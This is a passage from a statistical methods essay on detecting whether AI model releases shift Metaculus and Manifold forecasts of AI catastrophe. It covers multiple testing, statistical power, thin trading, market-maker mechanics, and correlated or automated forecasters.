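The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 40 tests lower it from 5% to 0.125%. The time-shift test can't reach that threshold with 199 shifts, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/200, or 1%. The correction is also needlessly strict when forecasts on different questions move together, as those on catastrophe questions probably do.

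A better method corrects for the search itself. For each set of placebo dates, the researcher estimates the effect on all ten questions and keeps only the largest. The largest real effect must then exceed 95% of these placebo maximums. If two questions always move together, they produce the same effects in every draw, so including the second doesn't raise the threshold. The researcher should first divide each effect by its usual size on placebo dates, or the most volatile question will provide nearly all the maximums. Andrews and Farboodi used a version of this method across bonds. For two window lengths, doubling the smaller p-value is enough, so 3% and 10% give a combined p-value of 6%.

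Comparing groups of questions needs a further precaution, because questions in the same group can move together. After a chatbot error, accident forecasts might rise more than extinction forecasts. A standard test could treat each question as separate evidence, even though unrelated news on the same day can affect all the accident questions. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with groups of companies, and some tests that should have given a false positive 1% of the time gave one nearly 50% of the time. They recommend comparing the gap between the groups after the event with the gaps on earlier days.

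### How small a shift 30 events can reveal

The following calculation is an illustration, since nobody seems to have published the volatility of the catastrophe questions. Suppose that a question's log-odds typically vary by 0.4 over a window for reasons unrelated to the event, and that there are 30 independent events. The standard error of the average shift is

0.4 / √30 = 0.073

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the true average shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.20 in log-odds. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The move from 4.4% to 5.2% is a shift of 0.18, so even 30 impressive releases would give slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting it.

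The pass-through makes a shift even harder to detect. The table gives the chance of detecting an average change in belief of 0.18. Its last column counts the 30 releases as 15 independent events because of the overlap in 2025.

| Pass-through | Shift in the published forecast | Chance of detection, 30 events | Chance of detection, 15 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | 69% | 41% |
| One half | 0.09 | 23% | 14% |
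| One quarter | 0.045 | 9% | 7% |

If the windows are long, the right number of events is below 30, because three years hold only 24 separate windows of 31 trading days.

Most releases are also routine. If five impressive releases out of 30 shift beliefs by 0.18 and the other 25 by 0.02, the average shift is below 0.05, and the chance of detecting it is about 10% even with full pass-through. Testing the five impressive releases alone would raise the chance to about 17%, if the researcher chose them without looking at the catastrophe forecast. Detecting an average shift of 0.02 would take more than 3,000 events.

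With these numbers, a study would probably detect no effect whether or not forecasters reacted to releases. Less volatile questions would help, because halving the noise from 0.4 to 0.2 also halves the smallest detectable shift, to 0.10. A researcher can replace the invented 0.4 with a measured value by adding artificial shifts of different sizes to the real history at placebo dates, running the full analysis and counting how often it detects them.

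### Starting from the jumps

A researcher can also work in reverse, by finding the largest jumps in the forecast and then looking for news that could explain them. This can reveal events missing from the original list, such as a speech or a new regulation.

Formal methods exist for finding the jumps. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and Mackay, 2024) uses change-point detection, which estimates when a stream of data began to behave differently, to help combine forecasts made at different times. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) models a market's log-odds as a mixture of continual small movements and occasional jumps, and filters out trading noise before separating the two. Without such a filter, many of the largest apparent jumps may be noise, especially those that disappear the next day.

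A wide window makes it easy to attribute a jump to a release that didn't cause it. In 2025, 96.4% of trading days were within 15 trading days of a release, so twelve randomly chosen days would all be that close 64% of the time (0.964¹²). A window of five trading days is more informative because it covers only about half of the year. If ten of the twelve largest jumps fell within five trading days of a release, the probability of at least that many doing so by chance would be only 2%, assuming the jumps were independent.

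When researchers look for news to explain jumps in a forecast without a fixed list of events, they can check their explanations by giving several people an unlabeled mix of jump dates and quiet dates and asking them to name the most important AI news of each week. If these people find equally important news for the quiet weeks, the explanations for the jumps are weak.

The largest jumps in any series also tend to overstate the effect of news, because they tend to be the ones where noise moved the forecast in the same direction. An explanation drawn from the jumps on Metaculus therefore needs testing on other data, such as Manifold prices or a later year.

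### Whether a forecast moves too much

A forecast can react to releases and still react badly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to check whether a series moves more than news can justify, without deciding what any piece of news should have meant. They define

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the forecaster at 20% who is waiting for the test result, the expected movement is ⅓ × 0.2² + ⅔ × 0.1² = 0.02. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and afterwards averages ⅓ × 0.24 + ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.14, so it also falls by 0.02. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain will show more movement than their fall in uncertainty justifies.

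Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made forecasts on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, and those with the most excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, the excess was only about 5%, excluding rapid changes that were probably noise. A Metaculus median may be closer to the Betfair result than to the volunteers', since individual errors partly cancel out.

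The test is hard to use on catastrophe questions because their probabilities are low. Total movement over the life of a question that starts at 10% should average 0.09. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bound, rejecting rationality at the 5% level from that question alone requires movement above 1.64. Each move between 10% and 15%, in either direction, adds only 0.0025, so the forecast would have to make 656 of them. Their more powerful version pools many series, but they recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3. A forecast that moves by half a percentage point every day for three years contributes less than 0.03 to that total.

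The sample of catastrophe questions is also biased, because no catastrophe has happened. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the time to the deadline, most of the expected movement comes from the one case in ten where the catastrophe happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. In the other nine, the forecast falls to zero in tiny steps, and the movement is much smaller than the fall in uncertainty. Forecasts in a sample without catastrophes will therefore appear to move too little even if the forecasters are rational, and for extinction that is the only sample anyone could observe.

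Random noise has the opposite effect. If the published figure has a fresh error of about one percentage point each day, the expected daily movement rises by 0.0002. Over a year this adds 0.07, nearly as much as the total movement a 10% question should have in its lifetime. Using weekly readings reduces the addition to 0.01 a year, and the test remains valid because a rational forecaster's weekly readings should still satisfy the same equation.

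Excess movement may come from overreaction to minor news rather than to important events. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people forecasting AI catastrophe do the same, minor stories add to the noise, while the most informative releases and incidents shift forecasts too little. An event study would then be even less likely to detect a real effect than the illustrative figures suggest.

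## When a few forecasters or trades move the number

Many catastrophe questions have only a few dozen participants, so their forecasts can jump when one or two people join, or stay flat for months when nobody does. Economists call the same problem in rarely traded shares thin trading. Around the start of 2025, for example, Metaculus gave a 25% chance, based on 37 forecasters, that an AI malfunction would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. By that autumn, the forecast was 40%, with 41 forecasters, according to a list beside dschwarz and will_aldred's cyberattack question. That is a rise of 0.69 in log-odds, almost four times the 0.18 that an impressive release might produce.

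### How Metaculus weights its forecasts

Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the recipe for the community prediction. The site takes each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Forecast number i then gets a weight proportional to

w(i) = e^√i

The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. On a question with 37 forecasters, the newest forecast has 9.4% of the weight and the oldest has less than 0.1%. With equal weights, each would have 2.7%.

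According to the FAQ, about √N people have to enter or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially on a question with N forecasters. The table tests this rule by applying the formula to a case in which √N new people join a question and all forecast above the current median.

| Forecasters already there | New forecasts (√N) | Their share of the weight | Where the new median falls among the old forecasts | Weight of a single new forecast |
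|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 6 | 43% | 88th percentile | 9.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 42% | 86th percentile | 5.4% |
| 400 | 20 | 40% | 84th percentile | 2.6% |
| 1,700 | 41 | 40% | 83rd percentile | 1.2% |

The rule works well because √N new forecasts have about 40% of the weight on a question of any size. It also fits at least one real case, in which a question on the arrival of general AI had 298 forecasters, almost 17 new forecasts came in within a week, and the median moved from 2043 to 2039. But the rule assumes that the new forecasters agree. If half of them are above the old median and half below, the median barely moves.

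On a question with few forecasters, far fewer than √N people can move the median. The middle half of the forecasts on the 1,000-death question ran from 8% to 60%. One new forecaster with a high number would move the median to the 55th percentile of the old forecasts, which is about 31% if they were spread fairly evenly between the quartiles. That one forecast would shift the median by 0.3 in log-odds, whether it was 45% or 99%.

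### Shifts that newcomers could explain

Four newcomers could have produced the whole move from 25% to 40%, even if none of the first 37 forecasters changed their forecasts. The newcomers would have had 32% of the weight. On the same assumption about the spread, if three of them forecast above 40% and one below, the median would be about 40%.

A companion Metaculus question with a lower threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion, makes this explanation more likely. It went from 136 to 141 forecasters over roughly the same months and stayed at 80%. If forecasters had become more worried about AI accidents, it should have risen too. Four new people with high estimates seems a simpler explanation than forecasters deciding that accidents would be no more common but much deadlier. For that, they would have to expect half of the disasters that met the lower threshold to meet the higher one too, up from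 31%.

Questions with more forecasters can have the same problem. The Metaculus forecast on whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity fell from 57% with 230 forecasters around December 2024 to 45% with 241 around March 2025, or by 0.48 in log-odds. If the other forecasts stayed as they were, the 11 newcomers had 32% of the weight, and seven or eight of them forecasting below 45% would have been enough to cause the fall. The quartiles also suggest a change in who was forecasting. The lower quartile fell from 24% to 13%, or by 0.75 in log-odds, while the upper quartile fell only from 88% to 86%, or by 0.18. If forecasters had generally become less worried, both should have fallen by similar amounts.

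The forecast fell from 68% to 30% across four readings, so one stray prediction is unlikely to explain the drop. But the people who joined in 2025 may have been less pessimistic than those who joined earlier. If so, the forecast could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, and changes of mind are what an event study is supposed to detect.

will_aldred's question on extinction within five years of AGI swung much further. In October 2024 it had 70 forecasters, a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. The median had risen to 7% by early 2025 and fallen to 2% by October 2025, when there were 142 forecasters. In log-odds, it rose by 2.0 and then fell by 1.3. The gap between the first median and mean shows that some forecasters were far above 1%. When opinions are divided like this, a few new forecasts can move the median from a low group of forecasts to a high one, or back. The first and last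 readings may also come from almost entirely different people. If none of the first 70 forecasters forecast again, they had only about 2% of the weight once there were 142.

Comments can also move a forecast. One user wrote that their comment had arguably changed the community's estimates on Metaculus' existential-risk questions by about 10%. It isn't clear whether they meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the estimate, and nobody can know what the estimates would have been without the comment. But researchers could easily mistake the effect of a persuasive comment posted a few days after a release for an effect of the release itself, so they should read the comments from any window with a large shift.

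The community prediction can move even when nobody changes their mind and nobody new joins. Metaculus lets people "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same number again, which makes it the newest forecast, and newer forecasts get more weight. On a question with 37 forecasters, reaffirming the tenth-oldest forecast would raise its weight from 0.5% to 9.4%. If the most worried forecasters reaffirm after a release, the median rises.

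Metaculus also now withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, and sends a reminder email first. For the malfunction questions, 10% is about a year. For the question on a 95% fall in population, which opened in 2019 and closes at the end of 2099, it is about eight years. The reminders could prompt a group of forecasters to reaffirm their forecasts on dates unrelated to AI news. If the published count still includes people whose forecasts have lapsed, it also overstates how many forecasts are active. If all 41 forecasts are active, the newest has 9% of the weight, but if only ten are, it has 20%.

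### How a bet moves a Manifold price

On Manifold, traders mostly deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sets the price by a formula. Manifold Markets' *Maniswap* explains the simplest version, the constant-product rule. If the pool contains y YES shares and n NO shares, then

y × n = k

price of YES = n / (y + n)

and k has to be the same after each trade as before it.

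Take a pool of 1,900 YES shares and 100 NO shares. The price is 100/2,000, or 5%, and k is 190,000. A trader now spends 50 mana on YES:

1. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares. It can do this because one share of each kind always pays out exactly 1 mana between them. The pool now has 1,950 YES and 150 NO.
2. To bring the product back to 190,000, the pool must have 190,000/150 = 1,266.7 YES shares. The trader receives the other 683.3.
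3. The new price is 150/(1,266.7 + 150), or 10.6%.

The bet has more than doubled the price. In general, the odds are n/y, and spending x mana on YES multiplies them by (1 + x/n)², so

shift in log-odds = 2 ln(1 + x/n)

A trade of 50 mana produces a shift of 0.81. A shift of 0.18, the size of the reaction to an impressive release, would take 9.4 mana, or about nine cents at the rate of 100 mana to the dollar that Manifold charged in early 2024.

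Pushing the price back down costs far more. Another trader would have to spend 633 mana on NO to return it from 10.6% to 5%, and would make a profit of 50 mana if the disaster didn't happen. That is an 8% return over the life of the market, and traders are already reluctant to bet on long-dated markets because their money is tied up for years. So when the price is low, a small bet on YES can cause a spike that nobody finds worth correcting.

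*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives Manifold's actual formula, which generalizes the constant-product rule by holding y^p × n^(1−p) constant. The parameter p lets a market open at a price other than 50% without wasting shares, and the two rules are equivalent if the market opens at 50%. In a market that opened at 5% with 1,900 shares of each kind, the same 50 mana would move the price to about 8%. Standing offers from other traders can also absorb part of a bet. The effect therefore varies between markets, and the researcher needs to know the pool size as well as the price.

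### How long a stray bet lasts

In a deep market with many traders, others should quickly correct a price that moved for no reason. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. In each of 817 markets, they randomly bet the price up five percentage points, bet it down five points or left it alone. Each bet cost at most 200 mana, or $2. Since the bets were random, they contained no information about the outcome.

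The bets opened a gap of ten points between the two groups of markets. After a week, the gap was 7.5 points, so other traders had undone 25% of the effect. They had undone 31% after 30 days and 44% after 60 days, or 41% excluding markets that had already resolved. In the half of markets with the most traders, 33% of the effect was gone after a week, compared with 17% in the other half. Markets with a matching question on Metaculus lost 47% of the effect in a week, compared with 23% for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

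Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers two reasons for the slow recovery. Traders don't like risk, so each bets only part of their money against a wrong price, and a small group may stop betting before the price is back where it started. In a simulation with 11 traders, prices recovered by only about 40%, no matter how much time passed. Traders may also take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something, and raise their own estimates. In the extreme case where everyone adopts the market price as their belief, the price doesn't recover at all.

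Catastrophe markets are probably worse than those in the experiment, which left out markets with fewer than ten traders and nearly all markets that would resolve after 2025. Both rules would exclude Scrooge McDuck's market on ten million deaths, which had nine traders and a deadline at the end of 2039. In his series with the earlier deadline, 10,000 deaths had a higher price than 1,000, so a trader could have bought YES on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 mana and NO on 10,000 deaths for 0.44. The pair would have cost 0.99 mana and paid at least 1 mana whatever happened. But the guaranteed profit was only about 1% after four years, and buying more than a few shares would have moved the prices enough to eliminate it.

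### Calm that comes from nobody looking

Low participation can also hide a real change of opinion. The Metaculus question on whether AI would be the cause of a 10% fall in population had around 400 forecasters in 2025 and gained about five a month. By the √N rule, about 20 people need to enter or update a forecast before the median moves much. Newcomers alone would take four months to reach that number, much longer than any sensible event window. Existing forecasters can speed this up by updating their forecasts, but they have little reason to do so on a question that resolves in 2100.

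Some forecasters may only copy the community median. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), one author, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimates that someone who did this on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Each copied forecast adds weight at the old median, and the paper points out that people lazy enough to copy also tend not to update, so the community prediction responds more slowly to news. Metaculus has replaced the points system that the paper criticised, but copying probably still earns a good score, because the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members.

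On Manifold, the price stays where the last trade left it. The copies of the billion-dollar market dated April and July 2025 are identical. If those dates are right, nobody moved its prices for three months, although the shorter time left before the deadline should alone have lowered the forecast for the end of 2025 from 15% to about 10%. Correcting for this deadline decay would then make a neglected price appear to have risen by about 0.46 in log-odds.

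### Correcting for thin trading

The most direct remedy is to take everyone who forecast both before and after the event and measure how much each person's forecast changed, instead of comparing two medians. This would exclude at least four of the 41 forecasters on the 1,000-death question, who had no earlier forecast. If the others hadn't changed their forecasts, the rise to 40% would disappear.

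Checking whether a few forecasters moved the number requires each person's forecasts, which the public chart doesn't show. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) studied whether forecasters exaggerate the chance that an event will come early. Metaculus gave them access to its data and helped convert it. A study of catastrophe questions would probably need a similar arrangement.

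The forecasters who return are also unrepresentative, because people who have changed their minds have more reason to come back to the site than people who haven't. Suppose three of the 37 forecasters returned after a release and each raised their forecast by 0.5 in log-odds. The returning group would show a shift of 0.5, but if the other 34 had seen the release and not changed their minds, the average shift across all 37 would be 0.04. Reaffirmed forecasts help correct this bias because they come from people who looked again and kept their number.

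A simpler check is to count the forecasts in the window and ignore any shift based on too few. For Metaculus, √N is a reasonable minimum, or six forecasts on the 1,000-death question. That question gained four forecasters in about ten months, which is about 0.5 per six-week window on average. Unless existing forecasters updated often, hardly any window would qualify, and the move to 40% would not count as a reaction to anything. On Manifold, counting separate traders is better than counting trades, because automated accounts make a large share of the trades and one account can make dozens in an afternoon.

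Days without activity also distort the placebo-date test. Suppose only 4% of the windows on a quiet question contain any forecast. Almost every placebo date then has a shift of zero, and any movement near a given release gets a p-value of about 4%, even if it came from one person with no interest in the release. The jump from 25% to 40% would look significant next to whichever release was closest.

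The researcher can avoid this by dropping the inactive days and comparing each event window only with placebo windows that had about as many forecasts. The test would then compare the jump with other changes produced by four or five forecasts on the same question, and there may be too few of these. A release that brings nobody back to a question is also weak evidence that people didn't find it alarming, and dropping quiet windows discards that evidence. A study should therefore report separately whether more people forecast after releases and whether their forecasts were higher.

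Wider windows collect more forecasts, but questions that attract few forecasts need impractically wide ones. At the rate the 1,000-death question gained forecasters, it would take 15 months to gain six more. Even the ten months or so between the two readings include most of the sixteen release dates of 2025, so nobody could tell which release, if any, had raised the forecast. Wider windows also add noise. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, the standard error of the gap doubled from 0.45 percentage points at one week to 0.91 at 30 days.

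Economists who study rarely traded shares have another method. The last recorded price of such a share may be several days old, so it seems not to react to today's news and then appears to react later. They therefore compare its price changes with the changes in the whole market on the same day and on several earlier days, and add up the effects. For a catastrophe question, the equivalent is

Δxₜ = μ + β₀Δzₜ + β₁Δzₜ₋₁ + … + βₘΔzₜ₋ₘ + εₜ

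where Δxₜ is the weekly change in the catastrophe forecast and Δzₜ is the weekly change in a busier series, such as the expected date of general AI. The total response is β₀ + β₁ + … + βₘ. If the news takes three weeks to come through in equal parts, an estimate without the lagged terms would find only a third of the effect.

Lagged terms should suit questions with hundreds of forecasters and some activity every week, but they are of little use for the 1,000-death question. Its forecast may have changed on only a handful of days in 2025, so a model with several lags would estimate almost as many effects as there were changes. The delay could also be months long, and several more releases would have come out by then.

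Researchers might also count only shifts that persist, on the theory that only real changes of opinion last. This test is weak on Manifold, where more than half of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets remained after 60 days. It can filter out a spike that regular traders reverse within hours, so it is useful mainly for busy markets.

The test is even weaker on a Metaculus question with few forecasters. A stray forecast keeps affecting the median until newer forecasts outweigh it or the site withdraws it. On the 1,000-death question, the first newcomer after the 25% reading started with 9.2% of the weight and would still have had 6.4% after four more people joined. At the 2025 rate, that would take ten months. The 40% figure would probably have lasted through any reasonable test period, whether or not anybody had changed their mind.

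## How many independent opinions a shift contains

A stray forecast is less likely to move the published figure when there are more participants, but extra participants add little information if they all rely on the same source. Suppose 40 people raise their forecasts of an AI catastrophe in the week after a release because they read the same alarming blog post. Their shift is closer to one independent opinion than to 40, because if the post exaggerated, all 40 forecasts are wrong in the same direction and averaging won't cancel the error.

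### The effective number of forecasters

The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a correlated group. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total error is nσ² from the individuals plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives

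variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from an AI model. At a correlation of 0.3, 41 forecasters are worth about 3.2 independent opinions (41/13), and 468 are worth about 3.3. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out, so even a million forecasters would be worth about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such ceilings in a more general model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

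Nobody can measure ρ directly on catastrophe questions, because a forecaster's error is unknown until the question resolves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of ρ in human crowds. If ρ were 0.1, the 41 forecasters would be equivalent to 8.2 independent opinions and the 468 to 9.8.

Suppose each person's reaction to a release contains an error of about 0.6 in log-odds. If the errors were independent, the error in the group's average would be about 0.09 with 41 forecasters and 0.03 with 468. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 0.34 and 0.33, so adding more than 400 forecasters would barely reduce it. Both figures are nearly twice the 0.18 that an impressive release should add.

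Agreement alone doesn't lower the effective number. If a release makes a catastrophe more likely, good forecasters should all raise their forecasts, and the effective number falls only when they share mistakes.

The correlation may also vary over time. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members all copy one opinion some of the time and decide independently otherwise. A correlation of 0.3 could come from a crowd that does this copying on 30% of occasions. Those occasions seem likely to include the weeks after a famous release, when everyone is reading the same posts.

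### Where the correlation comes from

People who worry about AI are more likely to seek out questions about AI disasters. Metaculus ran a week of forecasting on the world five years after AGI, partly inspired by a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common topic. The staff member who announced it in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put their probability of doom at around 60%. One organiser's opinion is weak evidence of what participants believed, and will_aldred's extinction question has a median of 2%. But advertising in places like the forum brings in people who have read the same authors and may react to news in the same way.

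Forecasts also travel from one site to the other. An account called MetaculusBot copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold, and *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the forecasts on 64 of them. The two sites' forecasts usually looked similar over time, which could mean that separate crowds agreed or that one site copied the other. Since Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of the 64, the post suggests that a Manifold user could write a bot that trades on the Metaculus forecast. Copying might also explain why, in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, Manifold prices seemed to recover faster from random bets when Metaculus had a matching question.

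Some links between Metaculus and Manifold are explicit. A trader on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* multiplied five Metaculus forecasts together to argue that a 14% forecast wasn't absurd. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* resolves according to whether Metaculus' forecast for AGI moves to before 2030. A shift that starts on Metaculus can therefore appear on Manifold too without anyone there having formed a separate opinion.

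Newcomers can also anchor on figures they have already seen. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), seeing each other's predictions makes people's own more similar and can make the crowd less accurate. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens to keep the first few forecasts from biasing later ones, but newcomers see it after that unless they have turned it off. Anchoring on a well-known estimate from elsewhere could even cause a shift without news. The Manifold trader's comment, for instance, also cited a forecasting tournament's range of 1% to 6% for extinction by 2100.

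Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a published market price becomes a common reference point because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The evidence comes from US politics, though, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that studies of how public forecasts affect behaviour have had mixed results.

### Automated forecasters

AI models are an extreme case of correlated forecasters. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made little difference. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / 2.54), although Spiro's estimate is 1.3. Similar training data is one possible reason for the correlation.

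Other tests support this. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Some of that correlation reflects legitimate agreement about which team was better, but averaging the seven forecasts barely improved accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

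Adding a different kind of model to a team improves its forecasts more than adding a similar one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots. Removing Grok 4 from the best team lowered its score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus' scale, even though Grok 4 ranked third by itself. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could replace it.

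Bots probably had little direct effect on Metaculus' catastrophe forecasts in 2023–2025, since the site excludes them from the community prediction by default. lsabor (2025) proposed a code change that would include them by default on new questions, but Metaculus' FAQ still says they are excluded. Manifold doesn't filter bots out of its prices. In early 2026, an account run by three Claude agents was trading there and commenting on AI markets.

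Human forecasters could also spread the models' errors by asking chatbots for advice. Spiro looked for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Community predictions moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the models' remaining influence was small and statistically insignificant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of that size, so it can't rule one out. Forecasters have probably become more tempted to copy the models since then, because by 2026 the best bots were nearly as accurate as the Metaculus community, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

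### Two markets on the same extinction

In early 2025, Manifold's two markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 were priced at 13% (Eliezer Yudkowsky's) and 5% (Martin Randall's). One explanation is that the two markets attract different traders. Readers who share Yudkowsky's pessimism are more likely to find his market, and if extinction markets behave like opinion polls, as scrooge mcduck argues, the price depends heavily on who trades.

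The other explanation for the gap is the difference in payouts. Yudkowsky's market refunds YES and NO bettors alike in 2027, whereas Randall's rewards only NO bettors. This would push Randall's price below what its traders believe, which fits the direction of the gap.

The refund also helps explain why the gap lasts. If both markets paid out normally, a trader could buy YES in Randall's market for 0.05 mana and NO in Yudkowsky's for 0.87, and collect at least 1 mana whatever happened. With the refund, Yudkowsky's market returns the 0.87 mana in 2027, leaving the trader with only a YES share that pays if everyone is dead.

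But payouts can't explain every such gap. At one point, Manifold's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 had a lower price than Randall's market on extinction by AI alone. Both reward only NO bettors, and the broader event can't be less likely. The trader who noticed this blamed the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The gap could also arise if the two markets had different traders.

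Both explanations probably contribute: different crowds helped create the gap, and the payout rule keeps it open. A researcher could check by looking for accounts that traded in both markets. If the same people were buying YES at 13% on one and NO at 5% on the other, the payouts would be the better explanation. If few people traded in both, the difference in crowds would be the better one. An overlap would also mean that a single group of traders might have caused a jump in both prices on the same day.

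### A new crowd after a famous release

A release can change who forecasts as well as what forecasters believe. The table shows an invented question with nine forecasters, none of whom changes their forecast after a release. For simplicity, every forecast has equal weight.

| Who is forecasting | Forecasts (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The original nine, before and after | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30 | 5% |
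| The nine plus four similar newcomers | adds 2, 4, 8, 20 | 5% |
| The nine plus four worried newcomers | adds 10, 15, 25, 40 | 10% |

The worried newcomers double the median, a rise of 0.75 in log-odds, although nobody has changed their mind. On Metaculus, which gives recent forecasts more weight, the four newcomers would have 57% of the total weight and could push the median to 15%.

Something like this may have happened on a capability question in spring 2022. After several impressive AI papers, Metaculus' expected date for the first general AI came six years closer, to 2036. Over about a month, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 70 newcomers would have had about 87% of the weight under Metaculus' current formula. People discussing the change at the time couldn't tell whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or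 publicity had brought in people who already expected general AI early.

The newcomers' forecasts are still useful, since they may know more than the earlier forecasters. But their arrival only shows that the release attracted a certain kind of person to the question, not that it changed anyone's estimate of the danger. A study should report these two effects separately. By the next release, the newcomers will have past forecasts to compare against, so a researcher can see whether they react to news or just started with higher numbers.

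### The case for discounting Metaculus on AI risk

Some forecasters think Metaculus deserves little weight on AI risk, however many people take part. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, once put the risk at 25%, about ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2 to 2.5%. The forecaster who wrote up the group's estimate argued that Metaculus encourages very shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting on AI there had done work equivalent to reading the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on the subject. The site also accepts forecasts from anyone with an account.

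People who forecast on many questions can still be accurate. A Samotsvety member who ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard that strongly rewards volume was about as accurate as the whole community. Giving skilled forecasters more weight also improves overall accuracy only slightly. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, it improved the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.122, though a commenter there notes that the difference can be larger for AI questions.

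On the Ragnarök questions, the skill-weighted forecasts implied a much lower risk than the standard ones, so giving less weight to weaker forecasters moved Metaculus further from Samotsvety's view. This is evidence that unskilled forecasters didn't cause Metaculus's low estimate, unless skill on ordinary questions is a poor guide to skill on these.

That exception is plausible. Nearly all the evidence for Metaculus' accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few years. The staff member behind the focus week would defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics, but would look at forecasters' reasoning before trusting certain long-term forecasts. Samotsvety has its own selection problem, because its members are unusually interested in AI. People who forecast as a group can also easily share mistakes.

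For an event study, an unreliable probability is less of a problem than an unreliable change in that probability after an event. Forecasters who give a question little thought might miss an important release or react to headlines about an unimportant one. One check is whether people who explained their forecasts in the comments changed them in the same direction as everyone else.

### Counting a shared reaction once

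The simplest remedy is to average the shifts around each event and treat that average as one observation. If 30 releases each affect ten questions, the researcher has 300 shifts but only 30 events. Suppose shifts on different questions around the same release have a correlation of 0.6. The ten questions then provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. With a typical shift of 0.4 from unrelated causes, the standard error of the overall average is 0.058. Treating all 300 shifts as independent would give 0.023 and make chance movements look significant.

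A second remedy is to cluster by user, treating all of one person's changes as a single group, because someone who raises ten forecasts after reading about GPT-5 has supplied one opinion. The researcher can average each person's changes, then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people at random rather than individual forecasts. Ideally each group would include a person's forecasts on both sites, but people don't always use the same name on each, so some will be counted twice. Clustering by user also can't correct for different people reading the same post, so the researcher still has to count each event once.

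Comparing the result with groups recruited in other ways also helps. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares only people who answered both the first and eighth rounds of a survey, so newcomers can't explain the changes. Among experts, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. That also became the most common answer among superforecasters, replacing "technology of the decade". Agreement between two separately recruited groups is better evidence than agreement between two Manifold markets, although both groups may follow the same news. The survey question is about AI's importance, so a similar comparison for catastrophe would need its own question.

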